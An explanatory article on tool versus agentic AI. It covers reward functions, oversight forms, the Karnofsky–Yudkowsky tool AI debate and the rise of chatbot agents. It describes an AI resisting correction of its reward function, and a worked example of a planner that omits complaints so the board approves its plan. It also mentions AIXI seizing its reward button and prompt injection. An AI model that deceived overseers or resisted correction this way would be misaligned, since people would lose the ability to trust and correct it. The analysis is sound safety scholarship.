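# Tool AI and agentic AI: real-world action, fixed reward functions and the limits of oversight

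## What tools, agents and reward functions are

A bank can use the same fraud-detection model, unchanged, in two ways. The model scores how suspicious each card payment looks, using facts such as how many payments the card made in the last hour. In one use, the bank sorts the day's payments by score, and a clerk works down the list, phones customers and decides what to do. In the other, the bank connects the score to its account system, which freezes any account with a payment that scores above some threshold. With the clerk, the model is a tool AI, a system that gives information or plans and leaves every action to a person. Holden Karnofsky used "tool" in roughly this sense in a debate of 2011 and 2012. Connected to the account system, the model is part of an agent (or agentic AI), a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of an objective, with little or no human approval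 of individual steps.

The same payment system often acts by itself on some payments and only advises on others. *ARMS* (2020), for example, describes automated systems that accept a payment, decline it or send it to a human analyst.

In 2020, Bank of America replaced staff investigations of reported fraud on prepaid unemployment-benefit cards with an automated filter, according to the *Consent Order* (2022) of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Until that September, when a cardholder reported an unauthorized payment, staff might check the location, pull cash-machine footage or phone the cardholder. From September 28, the bank rejected any claim that met at least one of the filter's three indicators, without further investigation, and for most of the period it also froze the account. The filter wrongly rejected claims from tens of thousands of people in California alone,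 and some cardholders went months without their benefits. In an internal presentation, the bank had conceded that real fraud findings would need a detailed review of each account, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". Two regulators fined the bank a total of $225 million, according to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*, and the bank settled with the CFPB without admitting or denying the findings. The harm did not depend on sophisticated software, since the filter was a short set of rules rather than a learned model.

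### Four questions about any system

Four things help place a system between tool and agent: who carries out the action, what access the system has, its horizon, and its objective. Access means the accounts, permissions, machines and networks through which the system can change things. The horizon is how far ahead the system counts reward when choosing an action.

Moving the fraud model from the clerk's list to the account system changes who acts and with what access. The horizon is still a single payment, and the objective is still a correct label. The bank could change those too by building a system that picks whatever actions keep fraud losses low over a whole year. It could also have a program draft a ten-year fraud strategy for the board to read, which would combine a very long horizon with no access. Who acts, the access, the horizon and the objective can vary independently, and each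 varies by degrees.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems on autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change, and in how consequential a setting), goal complexity and generality. Autonomy is close to the question of who acts, and efficacy is close to the question of what access the system has. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools such as browser control, both get 3 out of 5 for autonomy. For efficacy, AlphaGo gets 1 and Claude gets 3, since a move in Go changes nothing outside the game. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 on both.

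ChatGPT-3.5 could only write replies in a chat window, but it scores a surprising 2 for efficacy, above AlphaGo, because people read the replies and act on them. Leaving the action to a person reduces a system's influence without removing it. The grades are rough, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present them as heuristics, but they are enough to reject the idea of a single scale from tool to agent. *Active Inference* (2026) makes the same objection to the numbered "levels of autonomy" that engineers use for vehicles.

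How autonomous a system is depends largely on whoever deploys it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats autonomy as a setting in the software around a model, which an operator can adjust for each task and tool. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) list narrowing an agent's range of actions and shortening its planning horizon as separate ways to make it less dangerous.

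### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The *state* is the situation the program faces, such as the recent payments on an account and the customer's history. The *action* is what the program does next, such as letting a payment through, phoning the customer or freezing the account. The *reward* is a number the program receives after the action, and the *reward function* is the rule that produces this number. The *policy* is the program's way of picking an action in each state. The program learns by changing its policy to collect more reward.

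After each action the world moves to a new state, partly by chance, and another reward arrives. An action can pay now and cost later, so the program needs a single number for the whole stream of rewards. The standard choice, which *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) sets out, is the discounted return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward that arrives $k$ steps from now, and the discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1. The program looks for the policy with the highest average $G$.

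Take three monthly steps and two policies for doubtful accounts. Freezing them all earns 4 points in the first month, for fraud stopped, and then loses 2 points and 4 points as innocent customers complain and leave. Phoning each customer first catches less fraud and earns 1 point every month. With $\gamma = 0.9$:

- freezing: $4 + 0.9 \times (-2) + 0.81 \times (-4) = -1.04$
- phoning: $1 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 1 = 2.71$

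With $\gamma = 0.5$:

- freezing: $4 + 0.5 \times (-2) + 0.25 \times (-4) = 2$
- phoning: $1 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 1 = 1.75$

The rewards are the same in both cases, but the better policy changes with the discount factor, which determines how much future rewards count. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value at a discount factor of 0.9, and about 0.1% at 0.5.

Banks could plausibly use reinforcement learning. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) applies it to choosing the score above which a payment raises an alert.

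### What "fixed" means

Now suppose the bank's reward function counts fraud stopped but not complaints. Freezing then earns 4, 0 and 0 points and beats phoning at every discount factor. The customers still leave, but their leaving no longer appears in $G$. Fraud stopped has become a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the bank wants.

A fixed reward function stays the same even when people notice that it leaves out something they care about. The behavior of a program with a fixed reward function can still change, since the program can keep learning for years and get better at freezing accounts. Complaints about the freezes may even be part of the state it observes, but they affect its choices only to the extent that they help it predict how much fraud it will stop.

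People can keep correcting an objective instead of leaving it fixed. For example, a manager reads the complaints, subtracts three points for every wrongful freeze, and has the engineers train the program again. Most real reward functions fall between fixed and continually corrected, because developers hold the function constant during one round of training and rewrite it before the next. The risk then depends on how quickly corrections arrive compared with how quickly harm builds up, and people can only correct what they notice. A very capable system that maximizes today's function may also score tomorrow's correction as a loss. Keeping the function unchanged would then become an instrumental goal, meaning a goal the system pursues because it helps achieve another.

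### Training rewards, run-time objectives and instructions

People use the word "objective" for three things that behave differently: a reward developers use in training, a quantity a program computes while it runs, and an instruction in words.

A training reward is a number that developers use to adjust a model's internal settings. After training, the model can run without anyone computing that number. Training leaves the model with a tendency to act in ways that scored well, which may not be what the developers intended. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a typical failure in language models that are rewarded partly for correct answers and partly for putting them in the right format. If the problems are too hard for the model, the format score climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero.

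Training rewards vary in how closely they determine what a model will do later. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which the link was tight. Models that learned from the final outcome came closest to full planning, and models that learned from a reward for each step came closest to a rule that looks one step ahead. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) gives an example in which the reward determines less. In the video game CoinRun, the program earns its reward by reaching a coin at the end of the level. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit the training record equally well, and they lead to different behavior only when somebody moves the coin. *Scheming AIs* (2023) makes the general point that training makes rewarded actions more likely but does not settle what internal objectives, if any, the model ends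 up with. Whether trained models come to pursue reward itself is disputed.

A run-time objective is a quantity that a program calculates while choosing an action. Bengio and colleagues contrast a chess program that searches through possible lines of play before each move with a neural network that proposes a move immediately. The searching program scores the positions it might reach and picks the line that scores best, so editing the scoring rule can change its next move. The network has no scoring rule to edit, so its developers would have to change the reward and train it again.

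An instruction is a piece of text, such as "check these payments and freeze any account that looks fraudulent". It assigns no numbers, and its effect depends on how training has shaped the model's response to such text. Anyone with access to the conversation can revise it in seconds, which makes it the easiest of the three to correct. It is also the easiest to interfere with. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) explains that many AI systems do not reliably separate instructions from data, so a sentence that a stranger has planted in a web page or an email can steer the model.

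Developers train present-day language-model agents partly by reinforcement learning, and users then direct them with instructions. Usually, no reward is calculated while the agent works. Arguments about what a maximizer of a fixed reward function would do apply directly to programs that compute such a function when choosing actions. They therefore apply to language-model agents only to the extent that training has disposed those agents to act like such a maximizer, which requires separate evidence.

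### Forms of oversight

Oversight is people's ability to approve, watch, correct, stop or undo what a system does. Its forms differ in when a person steps in and what each requires.

| Form | Time | Understanding | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before | An action that can wait | What the step will do, and what follows from it | Permissions that block the action until someone signs |
| Monitoring during | Attention at the system's own pace | What normal operation looks like | Complete and accurate logs |
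| Halting | A faster response than the harm | Whether stopping midway is safe | A switch that works on every running copy |
| Undoing after | Repair before others rely on the change | What the system altered | Backups, and authority to restore them |

Approval gives the most control over each action but scales the worst. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. Trying to do so leads to what Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe as "approval fatigue", in which users click through so many requests that they stop reading them. The usual remedy is to require more approval for riskier actions. Kasneci and Kasneci would automate low-risk actions, ask a person to confirm medium-risk ones using evidence shown on the screen,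 and require an independent check for the most dangerous. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) would let an agent navigate between pages with only a log and a check afterwards, and reserves previews and confirmations for high-impact actions. Waiting for approval also leaves agents idle, which gives firms a reason to cut the checks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore suggests holding back only the steps that depend on the action under review.

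Monitoring lets the system keep working, but it is hard for the person watching. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Even experienced programmers fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes. As a machine handles more of the work, its operator also gets less practice, loses skill and is less prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues call this the "irony of automation", a phrase from a 1983 paper by Bainbridge.

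The fallback is to stop the agent and undo its actions, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that emergency switches and rollbacks will always work on agents that operate at superhuman speed or take irreversible actions. Asking for permission only after such an action is "notification rather than control", according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). Design can help with part of this problem, and *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends using drafts, dry runs and recycle bins instead of immediate final actions wherever possible.

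The Bank of America case shows how much the process for restoring access matters. According to the CFPB, Californians with frozen accounts generally had to prove their identity again through the state's unemployment agency, which in August 2020 was resolving 1% of incoming calls. In March 2021 the bank began to block cards instead of freezing accounts. A block also stopped every transaction, but cardholders could get it lifted by verifying their identity directly with the bank. The filter kept rejecting claims based on the same three indicators until June.

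## The Google Maps proposal of 2011–2012 and the reply to it

People cannot rely on halting an agent or undoing its work, which raises the question of whether a very capable system needs to act at all. Holden Karnofsky asked this in 2011, when he was evaluating a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run. The institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that outperforms people at every kind of intellectual work. According to Karnofsky, it assumed that an AGI would maximize a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes much as a reward function does. The institute's researchers therefore worked on making that function "Friendly", meaning compatible with what people want. Karnofsky thought they had overlooked a simpler option, a machine that would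 report its conclusions and do nothing else.

### A program that prints predictions

Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, argued about this in a phone call and emails that they later published (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). In the May 10 call, Karnofsky said that a computer able to calculate the consequences of different actions could just as well report them as act on them. Tallinn objected that the calculation itself might be dangerous, because a machine working on a hard enough question could turn the whole planet into computing hardware to find the answer.

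Karnofsky answered by email with an analogy to arithmetic. Computers overtook people at arithmetic almost overnight by running procedures that people already understood, without rewriting their own code or acquiring anything. He suggested that they might overtake people at prediction in the same way. On May 13 he sketched a two-line program that runs a function called `prediction_function` on a body of data and a hypothetical action, then prints the result. He thought this program would already count as an AGI if the function were as good as human prediction and ran on better hardware with more data.

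The sketch doesn't specify how the function works, and Tallinn repeatedly raised this omission. By June he was calling it a rug with all the potential problems swept under it. Karnofsky replied that people can evidently estimate what an action would do without performing it, and that a computer could do the same by evaluating a formula.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had made the related argument in 2008 that excellent prediction requires choosing what to think about next, that those choices need a goal, and that control over humanity would help with most goals. Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject this argument for programs that learn to imitate people in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. Their rejection only partly supports Karnofsky's position, since he had in mind a machine that would predict and plan much better than people do.

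### The wrapper argument

Tallinn also had an objection that works even if the predictor is harmless by itself. Somebody could connect it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. He imagined a program that repeatedly queries the predictor for the best data packets to send over the internet in order to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere. Such a program is a wrapper, a simple program that queries a tool AI repeatedly and carries out its answers, so that the whole behaves as an agent. It needs only a few lines:

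```
repeat forever:
    action = query_tool("Which available action leads to the highest P?")
    carry_out(action)
```

P is whatever quantity the wrapper's author chose. The tool does all the difficult work. The wrapper adds access and a fixed objective, and removes the person who would have read the answer. The bank in the earlier example built a simple wrapper when it connected its fraud score to its account system.

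When Tallinn asked whether adding such a loop would be trivial, Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely." He doubted that a program that could only send data would accomplish as much as a well-funded human being. But he mainly disputed that people would want to add the loop. Google Maps does not drive anyone's car unless somebody connects the car to it, and he thought no reasonable person would be tempted to do that. Even a greedy owner, he argued, would ask the machine for superweapons and keep control of it. He still called the tool "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted.

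The wrapper argument shows that a few lines of code can turn a tool into an agent, but not that a tool tends to become one by itself, since a person still has to write the loop and grant the access. The rest of the dispute was therefore about what people would do. Tallinn expected competing owners to cut the time their machines spent waiting for human input. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but expected the first owner to win outright before it mattered.

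In his last long email, Tallinn listed three things he thought Karnofsky had to believe: the first AGI would be a machine that only reports, its calculations would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to build a different kind of AGI. He put the probability of all three being true below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but might be close enough. He added that any prediction can be rephrased as a long chain of conditions, and that the institute's own scenario looked to him like such a chain.

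### Reporting the best action

A year later, Karnofsky (2012) drew a general distinction from the emails in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximize some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well, while the agent carries out the action.

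In symbols, let $f(a, D)$ be the predicted outcome of action $a$, and let $U$ be the rule that scores outcomes. Both designs compute

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \; U\big(f(a, D)\big)$$

which means the action $a$ whose predicted outcome has the highest score. The tool displays $a^*$ and the agent does it.

Karnofsky had already written this out as pseudocode in an email to Tallinn on May 18, 2011. In slightly plainer notation, it runs:

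```
1  score = build_score(user_request)
2  for each action in possible_actions:
3      outcome = predict(action, data)
4      value = score(outcome)
5      if value > best_value: best_value = value, best_action = action
6  report(best_action)
```

Line 1 turns the user's request into a scoring rule, about as well as a person who understands what a speaker wants. Line 2 loops through a fixed list of actions. Line 3 predicts the results of each action from a fixed data set larger than any person could process. Line 4 scores the prediction, and line 5 keeps the action if its score is the best so far. Line 6 presents the highest-scoring action in an interface like that of Google Maps, which breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and assumptions. A user who dislikes the result can change the request and run the program again. Karnofsky thought only the prediction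 function had to go beyond what people and computers could already do.

Karnofsky called it a category error to say that such a program "wants" anything. The program does maximize something in line 5, but only by comparing numbers in memory. It finishes after line 6 whether or not anybody follows the advice, and no line gives it a higher score if they do, so there is no reason to expect the display to be deceptive. Replacing `report` with `do` in line 6 would produce the agent. He also distinguished his tool from the oracles that the institute discussed, which he took to be agents that had their own goals and that people hoped to contain in a box.

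The proposal reflected a preference for trial and error over proof. Karnofsky estimated that if the institute built an AGI with a utility function that 100 of the world's most capable experts had checked, the chance of a catastrophic outcome would still be above 90%, because complex plans usually fail without feedback. With a tool, people could read its plan, find the mistake and adjust the request before anyone acted on it.

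Karnofsky anticipated three replies. The first was that AGI would come from a program that rewrites itself. He answered that such a process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. The second was that collecting data is itself a kind of action. He answered that a tool can treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more. The third was that developers would build agents anyway in a race for power. Karnofsky thought that anyone reckless enough to do so would also ignore the institute's safety theory. His remedy was security against those developers, which may be right but would not stop the race.

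### Four unexplained components

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) argued that a planning tool sounded safe mainly because Karnofsky had described it in English. The pseudocode lists four components without specifying how they work: understanding what the user wants, modeling the world, searching for plans, and explaining the chosen plan. Yudkowsky did not say that such a tool was impossible or a bad idea.

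A tool can misread the request in line 1 or predict badly in line 3, just as an agent can, and either error can make the wrong plan rank highest. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question. His safeguard was the person reading the report, so catching the error depends heavily on whether the report makes it visible.

Searching for plans is harder than line 2 makes it look. A plan of 20 steps with ten options at each step has $10^{20}$ versions, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 years. Yudkowsky pointed out that even a route planner does not try every route. A standard method, A* search, uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which partial routes to extend, and some faster variants guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best one. A general planner's recommendation would therefore depend on which plans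 its shortcuts make easy to find, as well as on the scoring rule, so a user who checked only the scoring rule would miss part of what shaped the answer.

Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to argue against the idea that an AGI could use the human prediction method on faster hardware. Anyone can calculate exactly what a given series of turns does to the cube, but it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in at most 20. Researchers did this by working out the mathematics, inventing new algorithms and running them on a computer cluster. A planner that beats humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code.

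This is a good argument against a simple `predict` function. A program that runs code it has just written is also harder to vet than one with a fixed procedure, as a commenter on the reply noted. But it doesn't follow that the planner must act outside its computer. Yudkowsky himself observed that people solved the cube without modifying their own minds, and a planner could do the same research on an isolated machine and print the result. Tallinn's question about a machine that seeks more hardware does become more pressing, because research can use up any amount of computing power and somebody would have to cap it.

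### Plans people cannot check

The strongest objection to Karnofsky's safeguard applies even if neither the user nor the machine has bad intentions. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the accurate answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations, with a score at the end of each branch. Similarly, if a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can verify that the protein will fold as the planner predicts. Yudkowsky wrote that after a dozen such answers, the user is accepting the machine's recommendations on trust.

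This problem affects any tool whose abilities exceed those of its users, including one with no goals of its own. It is less severe when an answer is easier to test than to find. A person who could not find a 20-move solution to a Rubik's Cube can still apply the moves and look at the result, and a laboratory can make a proposed protein and test it on cells. The dangerous cases are plans whose reasoning people cannot follow and which they cannot test on a small scale first, such as a change to a national payment system that only works if every bank adopts it at once.

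Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) argues that people would depend entirely on the machine's summaries to learn where its plans lead. The most efficient plan for some terrible outcome is a series of ordinary steps, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician. People cannot train the machine to summarize large plans well by checking its summaries against the plans' real effects, because they do not know those effects. They could train it on toy problems, but with no guarantee that the skill would carry over. Armstrong concludes that the ability to summarize is nearly the whole problem.

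Several of his readers thought he had overestimated how opaque AI systems were. One noted that many AI systems of the time stored their knowledge in a form people could read, and suggested using weaker AI systems to monitor stronger ones. Another answered that most of the better methods were already opaque. Either way, learning to read a system's internals is a separate research problem, and removing the system's ability to act does not solve it.

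A summary can also mislead by leaving things out. In the comments under his reply, Yudkowsky imagined a plan that would free up a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everybody's music collection. The program's report might not mention that effect. Every action has countless consequences, and a report that listed them all would be unreadable, so the program has to select which ones to include. It can select well only if something in it reflects what people care about. A fixed reporting format therefore has the same weakness as a fixed reward function, because both omit whatever their designers forgot.

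### Reports chosen for their effect

An obvious repair is to let the program work out what each reader needs to know. This changes the design more than it seems to. In Karnofsky's pseudocode the program ranks actions, and a fixed procedure then describes the winner. If the program also chooses its words according to what they will cause, the message $m$ becomes an action in its own right:

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m} \; U\big(f(\text{show } m, D)\big)$$

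Suppose a bank's planning tool scores plans by how much fraud they stop, and a rejected plan stops none. Freezing every suspicious account would stop 90 units of fraud, and phoning customers first would stop 60. The board accepts the freezing plan 10% of the time when it is described accurately, and the phoning plan 90% of the time. If the report leaves out the customer complaints, the board accepts the freezing plan 80% of the time.

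Karnofsky's program compares 90 with 60 and reports the freezing plan. If its fixed format covers complaints, the board reads about them, rejects the plan and changes the request. A program that scores its messages by their expected effect gets different numbers:

- freezing, described accurately: $0.1 \times 90 = 9$
- phoning, described accurately: $0.9 \times 60 = 54$
- freezing, with the complaints left out: $0.8 \times 90 = 72$

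It sends the misleading report. No one programmed it to deceive the board, and the misleading report simply scores highest.

In Yudkowsky's best-known example, a patient asks a machine how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The machine answers that the patient will inevitably die soon and that this report is 99.999% reliable. As the machine predicted, the patient then commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the report accurate. Yudkowsky adapted the case from a reader's comment to show that rewarding accurate predictions is not enough. Scoring answers by how good the outcome is could instead favor a useful falsehood, and scoring them by the patient's happiness could favor drugs.

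The example does not work against the program as Karnofsky wrote it. To pick that answer, the machine would have to compare possible answers by what the patient would do after reading them, and line 6 does not compare answers at all. An honest report can still upset somebody or change what it predicts, and modern proposals for non-acting systems have to handle this problem. But without a step that searches for answers with useful side effects, such a result would be accidental.

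Armstrong's claim that a tool would produce "seductive" plans depends on the same step. He imagined a plan to kill people one after another. The users would stop after the first two deaths, so the plan would achieve nothing and rank low. Only plans that people cannot stop, or never want to stop, would rank high. This holds if the machine takes its users' reactions into account. One commenter on Armstrong's post wrote that a tool in Karnofsky's sense reports which plans have the highest P, but does not try to make P high by reporting them. Another pointed out that considering people's reactions might also make plans more reasonable, since people would refuse the horrible ones.

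A developer could build the second kind of program accidentally by rewarding a tool for summaries that users approve of. It could also happen less obviously, through the prediction function. A reader commenting on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of part of the essay, noticed that "the outcome of action $a$" can mean either what happens if people carry out $a$ or what happens if the computer prints $a$. With the second meaning, the program ranks its outputs by their effect on readers, even though the pseudocode looks the same.

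Karnofsky was right that a tool need not have any incentive to deceive, as long as its developers keep the display separate from the score and define the prediction carefully. But such a tool is less flexible, because a fixed display will omit things that matter. If developers instead let the display adapt to its readers, they need a standard for success, and a careless standard rewards manipulation.

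### Whether most software only advises

Karnofsky also wrote that practically all existing software "can (and usually does) run as a tool", so people should expect the same of AGI. Yudkowsky replied with examples of software that acts without consulting anyone. A computer reallocates its memory without showing a pop-up window, and a car adjusts its fuel mix and stability control by itself. Factory robots move without first suggesting the movement to a worker, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people notice the small part of software they interact with and overlook the rest, and that in most cases human advice is impractical or adds too little.

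The counterexamples refute the claim that software usually separates calculation from action, but not the claim that it can. An engineer could make a stability controller print its recommendations, though the driver couldn't read them in time to prevent a crash. This matters for oversight because the ability to separate the two is little evidence that anyone will choose to. That choice depends on speed and cost, and what developers have chosen since 2022 is better evidence than either man's list of examples.

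Karnofsky also claimed that people connect software to the world only once they are very confident that it is safe. Stability control fits this claim, but Bank of America's fraud filter does not, because the bank knew that the filter was no substitute for a detailed review.

### The AIXI exchange

In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky tried to make the dispute more precise by using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives more weight to shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it in full, so Karnofsky assumed a good approximation.

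Karnofsky proposed a program that would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form, and answer questions about it such as "What will be its effect on ___?" Fixed procedures with no utility function would do the printing and answering, and the program would contain no code for carrying the policy out. People would study the policy, adjust the goal until the policy looked safe, and then implement it by other means. After many successful rounds, they could automate more of the process. Karnofsky treated the tool as a stage of testing and was willing to end up with something closer to an agent.

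Yudkowsky had two objections. The first was that AIXI's goals are defined over its own input data. It can rank policies by a signal on a wire, but nobody knew how to make it rank them by something in the world, such as the number of people cured. This objection is specific to AIXI, and Yudkowsky agreed that other designs might not share the problem. The second was that AIXI's policies are strings of raw output. Turning those into an explanation would take a system that reasons about what people understand, which makes manipulation possible. This objection applies to any planner that does not reason in human concepts.

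Karnofsky replied that ordinary software routinely overcomes this difficulty. He could not make sense of the raw calculations inside Google Maps, but he could see what he needed to know from the line on the map. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good interfaces for finding out, and asked for real cases in which developers had needed proofs of safety before running anything. A reader suggested cryptography and the navigation software of the space shuttle. Another lent support to Karnofsky's distrust of proofs by pointing out that encryption schemes with thoroughly checked proofs still get broken, for example when attackers work out the key from how long a calculation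 takes.

A different commenter explained that the map analogy fails because the programmers of Google Maps knew in advance that their program would produce routes, and that a line on a map is a good way to show one. A general planner would have to invent a suitable display for every subject, so it would need its own idea of what is useful for the reader to see. The commenter thought getting this right would mean solving the same problems as building a Friendly agent. Another commenter thought AIXI was easier to inspect than Yudkowsky suggested. If its inputs included all of Wikipedia, people could have it generate likely future versions of the encyclopedia and read about the effects of a policy there. This test is ingenious, but a policy that changed what people write would distort the results.

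Yudkowsky also wrote in his reply that Hutter, AIXI's inventor, had realized after talking with people at the institute that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. Hutter later denied ever saying this and called these mainly open questions. Yudkowsky acknowledged that either of them might have misremembered. The claim about AIXI therefore has to be judged on the mathematics, without Hutter's endorsement.

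Karnofsky (2016) revisited the subject in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, on the website of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He had once guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying about machines with the wrong values, and that the difference between tools and agents was likely one of them. After getting to know the field better, he changed his mind about what the experts had thought through, but this does not settle whether his pseudocode would work. His complaint that people too readily assumed an AGI would be an agent also found later support. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observed that studies of very advanced AI had typically treated it as the mind of a rational agent pursuing utility, an abstraction that began as an idealized model of human decision makers.

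## How chatbots were turned into agents, 2022 to 2026

From 2022, developers put the dispute between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky to the test. They built a general question-answering system, then had to decide how much it should do by itself.

### From replies to actions

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It was a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and a far more general one than Google Maps. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins that let it read web pages and run code, and in June it gave outside programmers function calling. The programmer describes some functions, such as "send an email" or "refund a payment", and the model replies with the name of a function and the values to use. The programmer's software runs the function and returns the result, and the model may then name another function.

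The model still produces only text, and a simple program around it carries out the actions. This program is Tallinn's wrapper, and OpenAI offered the parts for one within seven months of ChatGPT's release. Hobbyists built one sooner. Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop and let it set its own subtasks, appeared in March 2023, the same month as GPT-4.

Developers then gave the models wider access to computers. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", in which its Claude model receives pictures of a screen and replies with mouse movements and keystrokes. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, did much the same inside a web browser. Coding agents followed, including Anthropic's Claude Code in February and OpenAI's Codex in May. They read and edit a project's files and run its tests. On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which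 had a browser and a command line on its own virtual computer. It asked for permission before consequential steps such as purchases, and the user could interrupt it or take over.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT agent does not fit Karnofsky's claim that people wait until they are very confident that a program is safe before they connect it to the world. That day, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the agent experimental and wrote that he would not yet use it for high-stakes tasks.

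By 2026 agents could work for days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he kept up to 64 copies of Claude working over 11 days in May. They translated Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust.

### The speed limit of a human step

The shift to agents would not have surprised Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that this pseudonymous writer first published in 2016. Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person takes a share $h$ of the total time, and software does the rest $s$ times faster than before, then

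$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

However large $s$ becomes, the gain stays below $1/h$. If a task takes 600 minutes and a person spends 60 of them on approval, $h$ is 10%, and even infinitely fast software would give only a tenfold gain.

| Software speed | Software time (min) | Approval time (min) | Gain so far | Further gain from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 540 | 60 | 1× | 1.1× |
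| 10 times faster | 54 | 60 | 5.3× | 2.1× |
| 100 times faster | 5.4 | 60 | 9.2× | 12.1× |

The last column matters most for oversight. Dropping approval saves little time while the software is slow, but once the software is 100 times faster, the person accounts for 92% of the time and dropping approval makes the task 12 times quicker. The temptation to remove the person therefore grows as the software gets faster, even if approval takes no longer than before. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a person responsible for half the delay would limit any speedup from faster software to a factor of two.

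The calculation describes a single task that has to wait for approval. If a firm runs a hundred tasks at once and hires more reviewers, approval costs wages but need not reduce total output. A reviewer can also approve a whole plan instead of each step, which reduces $h$.

The formula also counts approval only as a delay. If approval catches one bad change in every 20 tasks, and each bad change would take 40 hours to repair, it saves an average of 120 minutes per task and takes 60. Dropping it would then be a mistake however fast the software became, unless repairs also became faster.

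Gwern expects people to lose even this role, and offers chess as a precedent. In "advanced chess", where people compete with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. By around 2007, people increasingly lost games through their own errors, including clicking the wrong square, and their contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. But chess has a fixed and complete objective, which is to win. A person who overrules a bank's software may be objecting to the software's objective, and that objection remains useful even if the software gets better at pursuing it.

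Large organizations have expanded their use of agents faster than smaller ones. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. They defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and execute several steps on their own. At organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% of respondents reported scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%. Chatbots were still the most widely scaled kind of AI. Only 37% of respondents credited AI with any effect on their organization's operating profit, about the same as in 2025.

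These are the respondents' own descriptions of their firms. They fit Gwern's prediction that large firms would want agents, but they don't yet show that firms without agents are losing to firms with them. A firm's decision to scale agents also doesn't show how closely anyone checks their work. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow adoption.

### Acting in order to learn

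Gwern also argues that a system allowed to act will become more intelligent, because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material starts to fail. A program that learns from tests at random temperatures needs roughly a thousand tests to locate that point within about one degree. A program that chooses each temperature needs about ten, because it can start at 500, move to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. In general, for an error of size $\varepsilon$, choosing the tests reduces the number needed from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

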